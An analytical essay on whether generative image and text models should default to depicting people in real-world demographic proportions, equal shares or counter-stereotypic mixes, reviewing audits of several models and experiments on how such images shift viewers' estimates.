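# Should generative models by default depict the world as it is or as it could be?

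## Why must a generative model choose whom to show?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a short written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web, until it can produce new images to fit new descriptions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer prompts with text.

Most prompts leave out a lot. A user who types "a nurse at work" wants a picture of a person but doesn't indicate that person's sex, race or age. A realistic picture has to show a particular person, so the model chooses these traits. An open prompt is one that calls for a person without saying who. A model's default is what it shows in response to an open prompt when the user gives no further instruction.

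A prompt can specify some of a person's traits and leave others open. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four image models a prompt about a woman in a wedding dress standing beside a groom, as part of *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a test set of 1,831 scenes. The prompt fixes the sex of both people but not their race, and all four models produced a white couple. Any picture of a couple has to give them some appearance, so a default only becomes visible across many pictures.

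A model that generates pictures of people will produce some mix of people, whether or not anyone intended that mix. "Choose" is a loose word for this, because a model has no view on who ought to be a nurse. Some pictures avoid the issue by obscuring the person. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson had online workers label the people in Google's image results in 2013. They had to drop "firefighter" from the study because the labellers reached a majority verdict on only 64% of the pictures, largely because so many showed dark silhouettes in uniform. A model can also return no image, as Google's Nano Banana 2 did for 21% of the open prompts that Dai and colleagues tried. Neither outcome is much use to someone who needs a picture of a nurse for a leaflet.

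Some researchers consider it a fault when a model fills in details that the prompt left out. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls any attribute that the prompt did not imply an "attribute hallucination", and gives the example of "a doctor" depicted as a man in a white coat. By that definition, a woman in a white coat is also a hallucination, as is every recognisable portrait made from an open prompt. Developers can therefore change which of these attributes appear but cannot eliminate them.

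Users can override a default by writing a more specific prompt, which makes the default matter less, but models don't always follow such requests. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image, a downloadable model from Alibaba, followed 97% of requests for the stereotypical attribute but only 54% of requests for the opposite one in the scenes where its default was strongest.

### Leaving it to the training data

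Developers who let the training data decide whom a model shows are relying on many earlier decisions by photographers, web publishers and caption writers, none of whom set out to collect a representative sample of the workforce.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed how much captions matter. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, with the images it was trained on. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in 10% of the model's pictures of engineers. The model appeared to have exaggerated the imbalance.

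Much of the gap arose because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual. Gender appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the engineer pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, the share of women was 10%, the same as in the output. A prompt that doesn't specify gender resembles those captions, so it draws on the part of the data where women are rarest. Across 62 occupations, the apparent exaggeration fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4 once the researchers compared the output with captions that were worded like the prompts and didn't mention gender. So 25% and 10% both describe the training data, and nobody collected either figure to estimate how many engineers are women.

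The data does not fully determine whom a model shows, either. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled some 200 million people in a public collection of 400 million captioned images. For each word they studied, they compared the mix of men and women appearing alongside it with the mix in Stable Diffusion's pictures for that word. The first accounted for a little over 60% of the variation in the second. The rest comes from subtler patterns in the data or from the model itself.

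Engineering choices made after training can also affect whom a model shows. In many newer image systems, a language model first expands the user's prompt, following standing instructions from the developer known as a system prompt. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, found that the expanded versions of plain occupational prompts such as "a botanist" contained gendered words the user had never typed, and far fewer of them when the system prompt was removed. Changes made only for speed can also alter a model's defaults. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared slow image models with the faster versions that replace them and found that the typical colours of objects had shifted, although each picture looked fine by itself. They measured attributes such as colours and backgrounds, not people, so this is indirect evidence. Naming the colour in the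 prompt removed between 74% and 90% of the shift, so most of it depended on the prompt leaving the colour unspecified.

The same prompt can produce very different people on different products. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four bare prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial models. Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men, and about 96% of both sets as white. Neither model's output reflected the actual population. A developer who never considers whom a model should show still ships a default, without knowing in advance what it will be.

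### Four possible targets

In spring 2024, Sim, Brigham and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the same model, for 100 photos of the face of a software developer (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, 2025). Labelling software classed 92 of the faces as men, 2 as women and the other 6 as neither. In the US workforce, women are 20.3% of software developers. If the model's developer does think about whom to show, there are four possible targets for these 100 pictures.

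| Default | Women among 100 software developers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 2 (the actual output) | The commoner group appears even more often than in reality |
| Proportional | 20 | Groups appear in the shares they hold in a stated real population |
| Equal | 50 | Groups appear in equal shares, whatever the real shares are |
| Counter-stereotypic | 51 to 100 | The rarer group is the majority, or everyone |

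Complaints about "biased" pictures often fail to distinguish the amplified default from the proportional one. Both show mostly men, but the proportional default shows ten times as many women. A proportional default is meant to match the present facts about a reference population, here the American workforce, so the number would be different for another country or year. A counter-stereotypic default serves a representational goal, which is an aim for who appears, chosen for its expected social effect rather than its match with the facts. An equal default usually does too, though some researchers use equal shares only because no statistics exist for what they are studying.

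These are long-run shares, but users mostly see only a handful of pictures. If a perfectly proportional model gives each picture an independent 20.3% chance of showing a woman, a batch of four will contain no women with probability 0.797⁴, or about 40%. The figure is 6% under an equal default and 92% at the 2% rate of the real output. A user who sees a batch with no women therefore cannot tell from it which rule the model follows.

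Labels in the research need careful reading for the same reason. Sim and colleagues showed people sets of four pictures per occupation. In the sets they call "probabilistic stereotypic", three pictures show the expected sex and the researchers picked the fourth at random, so a set for software developers has at most one woman. A proportional default would also produce a batch with at most one woman about 81% of the time.

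The choice of target also determines what counts as bias. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate this with ten pictures of chief executives, of which one shows a woman if the model follows labour statistics, five do if it follows parity, and all ten do if it follows a policy of affirmative action. They found that researchers use the first two as benchmarks and rarely justify their choice. A model that shows 20 women among 100 software developers is skewed on the bias score of Park and colleagues, which measures distance from equal shares, but almost exactly right against US labour statistics. Two audits could therefore agree on the facts about the same pictures and still report opposite findings.

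The idea that this is a design decision is older than image generators. Kay and colleagues set it out in 2015 for image search, where an engine picks among existing photographs, and described three models a designer could follow:

- **Stereotype model.** The designer exaggerates gender stereotypes, or goes on accepting results that already do. Users may well rate such results highly, because they match what people expect, but over time the results could make people's picture of an occupation less accurate and narrow the careers they consider.
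- **Reality model.** The designer corrects the results to match labour statistics. This would cost little in perceived quality, since Google's results were already fairly close to the real shares, and it might improve people's knowledge of them.
- **Balanced model.** The designer moves the results to equal shares or nearer to them. Users would probably think less of the results at first, and somebody hunting for a typical example would have fewer to pick from. Later, the authors suggest, views of the occupation might become less gendered and the ratings might recover.

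Kay and colleagues base the last prediction on cultivation theory, the idea that repeated media portrayals shape what viewers believe about the world, and on their own short-term experiment; they did not test long-term effects. They also noticed that how people are depicted matters as well as how many of each group appear. Pictures of women construction workers, for instance, tended to be sexualised caricatures, so adding more of them to the results would balance the numbers but improve little else. Kay and colleagues decline to say which model is best, but their inclusion of a stereotype model makes clear that carrying on as before is also a choice. Their list has no counter-stereotypic option. The risk of overcorrecting drew wide attention only in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of people of colour in German Second World War uniforms.

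### The same choice in text

A language model can avoid this choice a little more easily than an image model, because a sentence about "the developer" need not reveal the person's gender or race. It can no longer avoid the choice once a user asks for a named character or a profile of a typical worker. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) describes language models in this position as "free to choose" whom to portray.

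van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four language models for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, each with a name, age, gender and ethnicity, and gave no instruction about balance. They collected more than 1.5 million. For gender the models mostly worked in what the authors call a modal way, giving nearly everyone in an occupation the same one.

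A model can amplify an imbalance even if no single answer is a mistake. If "a software developer" means the most typical one, and four in five developers are men, then a man is a reasonable answer. But if the model gives that answer ten thousand times, none of those answers shows a woman. A proportional default requires answers that vary from one request to the next, so a model that always gives the most likely answer can't provide it. For both pictures and text, part of the dispute is whether an open prompt should be read as a request for a typical case or for a random draw.

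### What the experiments measure

The case for one target over another depends partly on how pictures affect the people who see them. Researchers have measured at least four different outcomes.

A factual estimate is a belief about a number, such as the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women, which Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate. A stated belief is one that someone endorses when asked, such as that a genius is more likely to be a man. Choices and behaviour include whom a person hires, which picture she picks for a presentation, or what career she considers. An implicit association is a link between a group and a trait, which researchers infer from how quickly someone responds.

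In the first experiment by Sim and colleagues, counter-stereotypic pictures changed implicit associations but not stated beliefs. The same pictures can even improve results on one measure and worsen them on another. Someone who sees 50 women among 100 pictured software developers might raise her estimate of the real share from 20% to 30%. Her estimate would then be less accurate, even if the pictures also made her more likely to interview a woman.

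Researchers usually measure implicit associations with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed word-sorting task. In the version that Sim and colleagues used, participants press one of two keys to sort words such as "he", "she", "genius" and "outgoing" into categories. In one round, words for men share a key with words for brilliance, and words for women share the other key with words for friendliness. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Someone who sorts faster when men and brilliance share a key gets a positive score, which researchers interpret as a stronger link between the two. The score is relative because it compares brilliance with friendliness and men with women. Psychologists still argue about how reliable the test is and what it measures.

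Researchers mostly compare groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In that first experiment, people who had seen only pictures of objects such as books and DVDs averaged 0.20 on the IAT, and people who had seen counter-stereotypic workers averaged 0.10. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about a third, which makes d 0.29. (The IAT's own result is also called a "d score", but it is a different quantity.) With a difference this size, the two groups' scores mostly overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would outscore a random person from the second about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

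Small effects are also easy to miss. Sim and colleagues planned for 176 people per group, which gives a study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of d = 0.30 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Their third experiment found no reduction.

Several empirical questions therefore bear on the choice of a default. Do pictures shift people's estimates of each group's real share, and by how much? Do counter-stereotypic pictures weaken a stereotype, or do viewers treat the woman engineer as an exception? Does any change affect hiring decisions or a student's plans, and does it outlast the session? Do such pictures ever harm the people they are supposed to help, and will users accept them? If the effects are negligible, a representational goal needs another defence. If they are large, someone still has to judge whether they are worth a less accurate picture of the present, because experiments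 cannot settle that question.

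## What do current models show when the prompt does not say?

Researchers audit a model by sending it the same open prompts many times and counting who appears. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues audited DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion and found that prompts naming an occupation produced historical stereotypes rather than the present workforce, as Gupta and Brown recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Results from 2025 and 2026 are less uniform. Many models still exaggerate male majorities, but some come close to labour statistics, some show roughly equal numbers of men and women, and a few reverse the real proportions. The newest commercial generators in these studies were current in January 2026, so the products now on sale may behave differently.

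### Pictures of people at work

Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" that covered 20 occupations in five wordings. Software labelled 76.4% of the people as men. The share was 77% in the oldest version, rose to 81% in Stable Diffusion XL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women appeared 20 to 31 percentage points less often than in US labour statistics, depending on the version.

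Some of this is exaggeration of an existing majority. Between 97% and 100% of the pictured programmers were male, compared with 78% in the workforce. But women make up 48% of American scientists and only 1% to 18% of the pictured ones. Even in the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. A model that only exaggerated majorities would have shown a higher share of women in most of those jobs than the workforce has.

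There is some reason to doubt that last figure. In Gupta and Brown's data, Stable Diffusion XL shows teachers as mostly men, but when Raza, Powers and colleagues tested a faster variant of the same model in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), all ten teachers were women. Gupta and Brown checked their labelling software by eye on 50 pictures, which is too few to tell whether its errors are more common for some jobs.

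Commercial models show a milder version of the same tilt. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 75 prompts to each of 13 models and collected 965 pictures. For male-dominated jobs, 93% of the pictures showed men, who make up 81% of US workers in those jobs. The figures were 68% and 50% for mixed jobs, and 22.5% and 17% for female-dominated jobs. Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes, but the averages support this only for male-dominated jobs. For female-dominated jobs, the imbalance was slightly smaller in the pictures than in the workforce, though the difference could be chance.

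A model's default also depends on how the prompt is worded. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked Midjourney, a popular commercial generator, for one picture of each of 67 occupations and got 55 men. When they described each role without naming it, for instance "someone who helps people in hospital" for a doctor, they got 44 men. The sex of the person pictured changed for 15 occupations, 13 of them from a man to a woman. One picture per job is too few to show whether Midjourney exaggerates the gender imbalance in any particular job.

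### The benchmark decides the verdict

Three of the models that Contreras tested show how much depends on the yardstick. The figures are the percentage of men.

| | Male-dominated jobs | Mixed jobs | Female-dominated jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 81 | 50 | 17 | 49 |
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 96 | 40 | 4 | 47 |
| Imagen 4 Fast (Google) | 88 | 60 | 24 | 57 |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 64 | 44 | 38 | 49 |

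Gen-4 and Nova Canvas look equally balanced when all jobs are combined, but they differ within individual jobs. Gen-4 exaggerates real imbalances more than any of the other 12 models, with pictures that are 44% further from an even split than the workforce is. Nova Canvas has the best parity scores of all 13 models but is the furthest from labour statistics, because it shrinks the real imbalance by 59%.

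Imagen 4 Fast shows the opposite pattern. It fails the test for equal shares in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, yet its average departure from the labour figures is only 0.6%. That average makes it look a little more accurate than it is, because it exaggerates the imbalance by 22% in male-dominated jobs and softens it by 21% in female-dominated ones, and the two nearly cancel out. The samples are also small. With 25 pictures per group, any count from 8 to 17 men passes as equal. Contreras also used language models to look up the labour figures.

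The result also depends on which country's figures are used for comparison. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, made 21,140 pictures with five models, using English and German prompts, and compared them with German employment figures. They did not find that the models exaggerated the real split between men and women. In technical jobs, four of the five models showed a smaller male majority than the German workforce has. One of the five was Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which underrepresented women by 20 points when Gupta and Brown compared it with American figures.

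The two studies differed in jobs and prompts as well as country. Some of the German prompts also used feminine job titles, which may have raised the overall share of women. But on Klassert and colleagues' other measure, distance from equal shares, none of the five models met their threshold for an unbiased model.

### "A person" is often a woman

A prompt like "a person" names no occupation whose sex ratio a model could match, and humanity is split about evenly between the sexes, so a proportional default and an equal one would give the same result. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) made 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025, including 576 from prompts that left the sex open. "A person" produced 73% women and "a warm person" 71%, although the researchers had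 expected mostly men.

The prompt "a competent person" produced 23% women. With Stable Diffusion, the share fell from 87.5% under the plain prompt to zero, in 64 pictures. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women under the plain prompt may come from developers' attempts to correct earlier bias. If so, adding the word "competent" undid that correction.

Balestri found that the prompt's wording also affected the gender GPT Image 1.5 depicted. It showed men in 99% of pictures for "a human being" but women in 72.5% for "someone". Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women in at least 86% of pictures for each of the four wordings he tested.

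The images also differ in how they depict men and women, which a count does not capture. In the other 768 portraits, where the prompt specified the sex, Weinmann and colleagues found that women smiled more broadly, tilted their heads further and had faces that filled less of the frame. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) reports wrinkles or grey hair on 30% of the men and 16% of the women in occupational pictures.

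### Why a model exaggerates a majority

The exaggeration starts in the training data. Seshadri and colleagues found that women engineers appear least often in images whose captions resemble an open prompt. Balestri also cites a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, which found stronger gender bias in online images than in the accompanying text.

The way a model draws can then widen the gap. Most of these image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step the model predicts which part of the image is noise. With a technique called classifier-free guidance it makes this prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and stretches the difference:

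guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1, guidance is off and the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Higher values make the picture look more clearly like what the prompt names.

Stronger guidance makes images less varied. An earlier form of guidance used a separate program that classifies images. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reports that strengthening this guidance concentrates the output on images the classifier scores as most typical, which makes the pictures sharper but less diverse. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a method that needs no separate classifier but has the same trade-off, and warns that anyone who uses such a method must ask whether the lost diversity is acceptable.

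An idealised calculation shows how guidance can shrink a minority's share of the output. Suppose women are half of all the people in the training pictures but only 20% of the engineers. A pictured man is four times as likely as a pictured woman to be an engineer. Guidance in effect raises that ratio to the power *w*, which Gupta and Brown set to 7.5 for all their models. At *w* = 1 the odds stay at 4 to 1 and women remain 20% of the output. At *w* = 2 the odds become 16 to 1, and women drop to about 6%.

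Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but experiments show the same trend. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports a test on a toy dataset in which handwritten digits stood for occupations and red or green ink for gender. The share of red ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. With guidance off, the model's output stayed within about two percentage points of those shares, and the gap grew as the guidance scale rose. Most of that growth came at low scales, so slightly lowering a high scale may do little. Digits are very different from portraits, but *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that stronger guidance can change who appears.

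Language models reach a similar result without guidance, because they tend to give the most likely answer every time. In at least half of the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues studied, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium made every worker the same sex.

None of this explains the general tilt towards men. Guidance pushes images towards whichever group the model links more strongly with the prompt, and in the toy experiment, reversing the classifier's bias also reversed the amplification. Guidance alone should make images of nurses more female, and it doesn't explain why mixed jobs come out mostly male. A more likely cause is that men appear more often in pictures of work generally, but outsiders can't check this for commercial models whose training data is secret.

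### When the default overshoots

Results from DALL·E 3 vary widely. Leppälampi and colleagues used it through ChatGPT in spring 2024 to generate 311 pictures of workers, and 87% showed men. Even for jobs where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, fewer than half of the pictures showed a woman.

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, used the same model through OpenAI's interface for programmers. Women were the majority in the pictures for 28 of 30 professions. They made up 78% of the chief executives and 73% of the pilots, compared with about 6% of real pilots. Some of the percentages don't fit the reported 50 pictures per job, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the direction is clear. The interface had rewritten the prompts, in one case turning "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman, so the difference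 probably comes more from the software around the model than from the model itself.

Raza and colleagues tested five models for overcorrection, with ten pictures per prompt. Under open prompts, only DALL·E 3 clearly reversed the stereotypes, showing seven women among ten chief executives and three among ten nurses. The other four models showed no women among their software engineers. Most of the overcorrection appeared when the researchers explicitly asked for diversity, which changed Grok-2's chief executives from ten men to ten women. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) reports that methods that add variety often add it where the historical or cultural setting makes it implausible, and gives Adobe Firefly as an example.

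Under open prompts, text models overshoot real-world proportions more often than one would expect from the image audits. Van der Linden and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 made 85% of its software developers women, against 20% in the US workforce, and 78% of its engineers, against 15%. All four language models they tested made most chefs women, although the real figure is 23%. Of 164 combinations of model and occupation, 27 reversed the real gender majority, 20 of them towards women. Truck drivers, electricians and construction workers stayed overwhelmingly male.

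### Which target do the defaults resemble?

When the prompt does not specify sex, the most common default is still to exaggerate the share of men in male-dominated jobs, and usually to show too many men in mixed jobs as well. Nova Canvas comes closest to showing men and women equally. DALL·E 3 goes against the stereotype when used through its API, as does Gemini 2.5 when it writes profiles of engineers.

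Ideogram 1.0, which Leppälampi and colleagues tested in March 2024, comes closest to a proportional default. They sorted occupations into five bands by the share of women in the Finnish workforce, and the share of Ideogram's pictures that showed women fell within the range of every band. In jobs where 10% to 40% of workers are women, for example, 35% of the pictures showed women. DALL·E 3's share fell outside the range in four of the five bands, even though bands this wide are easy to match.

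For race, most image models amplify the white majority. In four of the five models that Klassert and colleagues tested, 68% to 91% of faces were white under English prompts, compared with 43% for DALL·E 3. Switching to German raised the white share for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 68% to 97%. Classification software labeled nobody in Balestri's 1,600 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as Black or Asian, which fits no plausible reference population for "a person". An average can also hide stereotypes about particular roles. In the pilot by Raza and colleagues, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL made all ten chief executives white and all ten athletes Black.

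Language models err in a different direction. Van der Linden and colleagues found white workers underrepresented by about 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. Black workers have a much smaller share to begin with, so a 9-point loss removes them almost entirely from many occupations. Gemini 2.5 came closest to matching the real workforce's racial variation within occupations, yet 99.9% of the housekeepers it generated were Hispanic.

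## Do images change what people think the real proportions are?

Images do change people's estimates of real proportions, at least for a few minutes, though the most careful estimate of the effect is small. Researchers usually test this by showing people six or eight pictures and then asking them to guess the real percentage. The pictures can make that guess more or less accurate, depending on what the person believed beforehand, but few of the experiments measure that prior belief.

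### Eight search results

Kay and colleagues asked American online workers what percentage of people in an occupation are women. To hide the study's purpose, they also asked about the job's usual education, its prestige and whether it was growing. Two weeks later, the same people saw eight pictures for that occupation. The pictures came from real Google results, but the researchers chose the mix of men and women. Some sets were all male or all female, some were evenly split, and others matched the labour statistics or reversed them. Each person picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation, rated the results, and then answered the four questions again.

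Real differences between occupations accounted for about 72% of the variation in the first round of guesses. People therefore know which jobs employ more women, but the 72% figure would be just as high if everybody guessed ten points too high.

Kay and colleagues then fitted an equation to the second round, with every share written as a number from 0 to 1:

estimate after = 0.074 + 0.803 × estimate before + 0.070 × share of women shown

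Someone who first estimated 20% women ends at about 23% after seeing eight pictures of men and at about 30% after seeing eight pictures of women. The increase after seeing only men is probably due to regression to the mean. A guess is partly luck, so people who guessed unusually low the first time tend to guess higher the second time, whatever they have seen in between. Similarly, someone who began at 80% drops to 79% even after seeing only women. Kay and colleagues had no group that saw no pictures, so this drift can't be separated from the effect of seeing pictures at all.

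The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than the change from the first guess. It is 7 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 12 based on the standard error. But this difference comes from the most extreme swap possible. According to this equation, changing the default for images of software developers from proportional (20% women) to equal (50%) would raise estimates by about 2 points. Correcting the amplified default of 2% women to a proportional one would raise them by a little over 1 point.

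### Six AI-generated faces

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) is the closest test of image generators. The researchers showed Americans six generated pictures, asked a few questions about each one, and then asked for a single percentage. The "non-inclusive" pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, and the "inclusive" ones from versions the researchers had retrained to show more varied people. Half the participants read that the pictures were AI-generated and half that an artist had made them. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

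| Question | Non-inclusive set | Inclusive set |
|---|---|---|
| What share of chefs, dietitians or journalists is white? | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| What share of accountants, "math scientists" or tailors is male? | Six men | Three men, three women |
| What share of Middle Eastern men has a beard? | Six bearded men | Varying amounts of facial hair |
| What share of Middle Eastern women wears a head cover? | Six with a head cover | Three with, three without |

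Each participant in the first two studies saw pictures of only one occupation. In all four studies, people who saw the inclusive set gave lower percentages than people who saw no pictures. The non-inclusive set raised the percentages in three studies, but in the one that asked about white workers, seeing six white faces made no significant difference. Perhaps people already assumed that most chefs and journalists were white.

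The all-male sets were realistic examples of what the model produces. AlDahoul and colleagues also generated 10,000 pictures for each occupation, and women made up 0.6% of the tailors and 9% of the accountants. At those rates, six pictures of tailors would all show men about 97% of the time, and six pictures of accountants would all show men about 56% of the time. Six pictures of chefs would all show white people only about 5% of the time, because 61% of the model's chefs were white.

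### Is a lower estimate a better one?

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower percentages as a reduction in bias, but they don't compare them with the real shares. A lowered guess is closer to the truth only if the real figure is below the midpoint of the old and new guesses. Suppose someone thinks 70% of an occupation is male and says 60% after seeing a mixed set of pictures. The new guess is more accurate if the real figure is 55% and less accurate if it is 68%, but the drop counts as a reduction in bias in both cases.

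The inclusive pictures probably made people's estimates for accountants more accurate. Women hold more than half of American accounting jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so six pictures of men push anyone who thinks most accountants are men further from the truth. Tailors are harder to judge, because the official category also covers dressmakers and sewers, most of whom are women. Kay and colleagues left tailors out of their study because people use different words for the men and the women who do the job. "Math scientist" has no exact counterpart in the official list. AlDahoul and colleagues put all three occupations in one plot, which hides any difference between them.

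The question about white workers has more than one right answer because US labour statistics count most Hispanic workers as white, while the experiment treated Latino people as a separate group. White people made up one in six of those shown in the inclusive set, but under either definition their real share of the country's chefs, dietitians and journalists is far higher. Someone who started with an accurate figure would become less accurate by moving towards those pictures. There is no official figure for beards and head covers, and the answer would depend on which countries count as Middle Eastern.

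The effect of a default depends on what a person believed before seeing the pictures. The table illustrates this for software developers, about 20% of whom are women. It uses a simplified version of Kay and colleagues' result, which assumes that a person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old estimate (93%) and the proportion shown in the pictures (7%), with no drift towards the middle.

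| Estimate before | After 2% women (amplified) | After 20% (proportional) | After 50% (equal) | After 100% (counter-stereotypic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| 40% | 37.3% | 38.6% | 40.7% | 44.2% |

Only the proportional default never makes anyone's estimate less accurate. But it corrects estimates slowly, and someone who badly underestimates the share of women in a job learns more from pictures that overstate it. Even the amplified default, which understates that share, helps someone who overestimates it. A developer who wants viewers to have accurate estimates would need to know which mistake is more common, and the answer could differ from job to job.

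### Film posters, magazine covers and watches

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) reports three further experiments, with 1,800 Americans in total, that used existing media instead of generated faces. Participants saw eight images and answered questions about each one before seeing the next, except for a comparison group, which again saw no images. Each condition had 200 people.

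The film-poster experiment comes closest to asking for a factual estimate. One group saw posters with only white actors and another saw a racially mixed selection. The researchers then asked what percentage of white, Black, Asian and Latino employees "play a leading role in their organization". They report overall averages and the differences between groups, from which the approximate average for each condition follows if the conditions were equal in size:

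| Employees | No posters | Mixed posters | All-white posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| Asian | 29% | 28% | 19% |
| Latino | 19% | 23% | 16% |

The mixed posters raised the estimates for Black and Latino employees but had no detectable effect on the estimate for Asian employees. The all-white posters lowered all three estimates and raised the estimate for white employees by 6 points.

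It is unclear what these numbers estimate. Taken literally, the question is about the fraction of each group's employees who are leaders, yet the average answer for white employees was 62%, and very few workplaces have six leaders for every ten staff. Many participants probably gave each group's share of all leaders instead. Not everyone can have done so consistently, because the four averages add up to 132%.

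On either reading, many of the guesses were too high before anyone saw a poster. About 14% of Americans are Black and about 7% are Asian, so both groups would have to be heavily overrepresented among leaders for the guesses of 25% and 29% to be right. If the question is read literally, the true figures are low for every group. The mixed posters therefore probably made the estimate for Black employees less accurate, while the all-white posters probably made the estimates for Black and Asian employees more accurate. The all-white posters are still not a fair picture of American leadership; they lowered guesses that were already too high.

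In a supplementary experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people advertisements for luxury watches and asked what proportion of households in each racial group earns more than $500,000 a year. Advertisements with only white models lowered the estimates for every group, even white households, for which the average fell by about 3 points. Mixed advertisements made no significant difference. The researchers call the drop a negative effect, but it almost certainly brought the estimate for white households closer to the truth. The threshold was slightly above the median income of the top 2% of households, so the true national proportion is only about 1%, and an average that fell by about 3 points must have started at about 3% or more.

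In the magazine experiment, people saw eight *Vogue* covers and then guessed what percentage of Americans associate words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with each group. This measures beliefs about other people's opinions, although the paper calls it perceived attractiveness. Compared with no covers, the mixed covers raised the figure by 9 points for Asian people and 5 for Latino people. The 3-point rise for Black people was not statistically significant. The figure for white people rose by 8 points, almost exactly as much as when all eight models were white. If bias means the gap between white people and each other group, the mixed covers left it about the same for Asian people and slightly wider for Latino and Black people.

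The last of the three experiments measured agreement with the belief that women in popular media are hired for their looks rather than their acting. People who saw posters of actresses in revealing clothes agreed more strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Posters of actresses in less revealing clothes had no detectable effect. The paper's title claims that inclusive content reduces biases, but this fits only some of its results. In several cases, the clearer finding is that stereotyped images changed people's responses and the alternative had no measurable effect.

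### When the images themselves are wrong about age

Age gives a cleaner test, because census data contradict the stereotype that women are younger than men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women consistently appear younger than men. There is no systematic age difference between men and women in the American workforce. In the service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year the researchers checked, but Google's images for occupations in those industries showed men as older.

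Guilbeault and colleagues then ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 459 people in the United States. Searching Google for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with youth and affected whom they preferred to hire. For the workforce as a whole, the stronger association is also less accurate. We can be less sure about particular jobs, because the census figures available to the researchers gave age and sex together only for broad industries.

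A default that counts only men and women could still mislead people about age. For example, a model could show exactly 20 women among 100 software developers but make all 20 look like recent university graduates.

### Did people change their minds or only their answers?

A percentage that someone types just after seeing a row of pictures may not reflect what they believe. It may instead reflect anchoring, the tendency of numerical guesses to move towards a number the person has just had in mind, even an irrelevant one. Participants in the accountant study had to label the sex of each person they saw, so someone who had just clicked "male" six times had an obvious number to anchor on when asked what percentage of accountants are men.

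The same task also makes the study's purpose easy to guess. People label the race of six faces and then estimate the share of white workers, so some will give the answer they think the researchers want. Kay and colleagues hid their purpose better, with decoy questions and only one set of pictures per occupation. Their two-week gap between estimates also helped, because few people would remember their first answer well enough to repeat it or adjust it deliberately. But the gap doesn't rule out anchoring, since people gave their second estimate directly after seeing the pictures.

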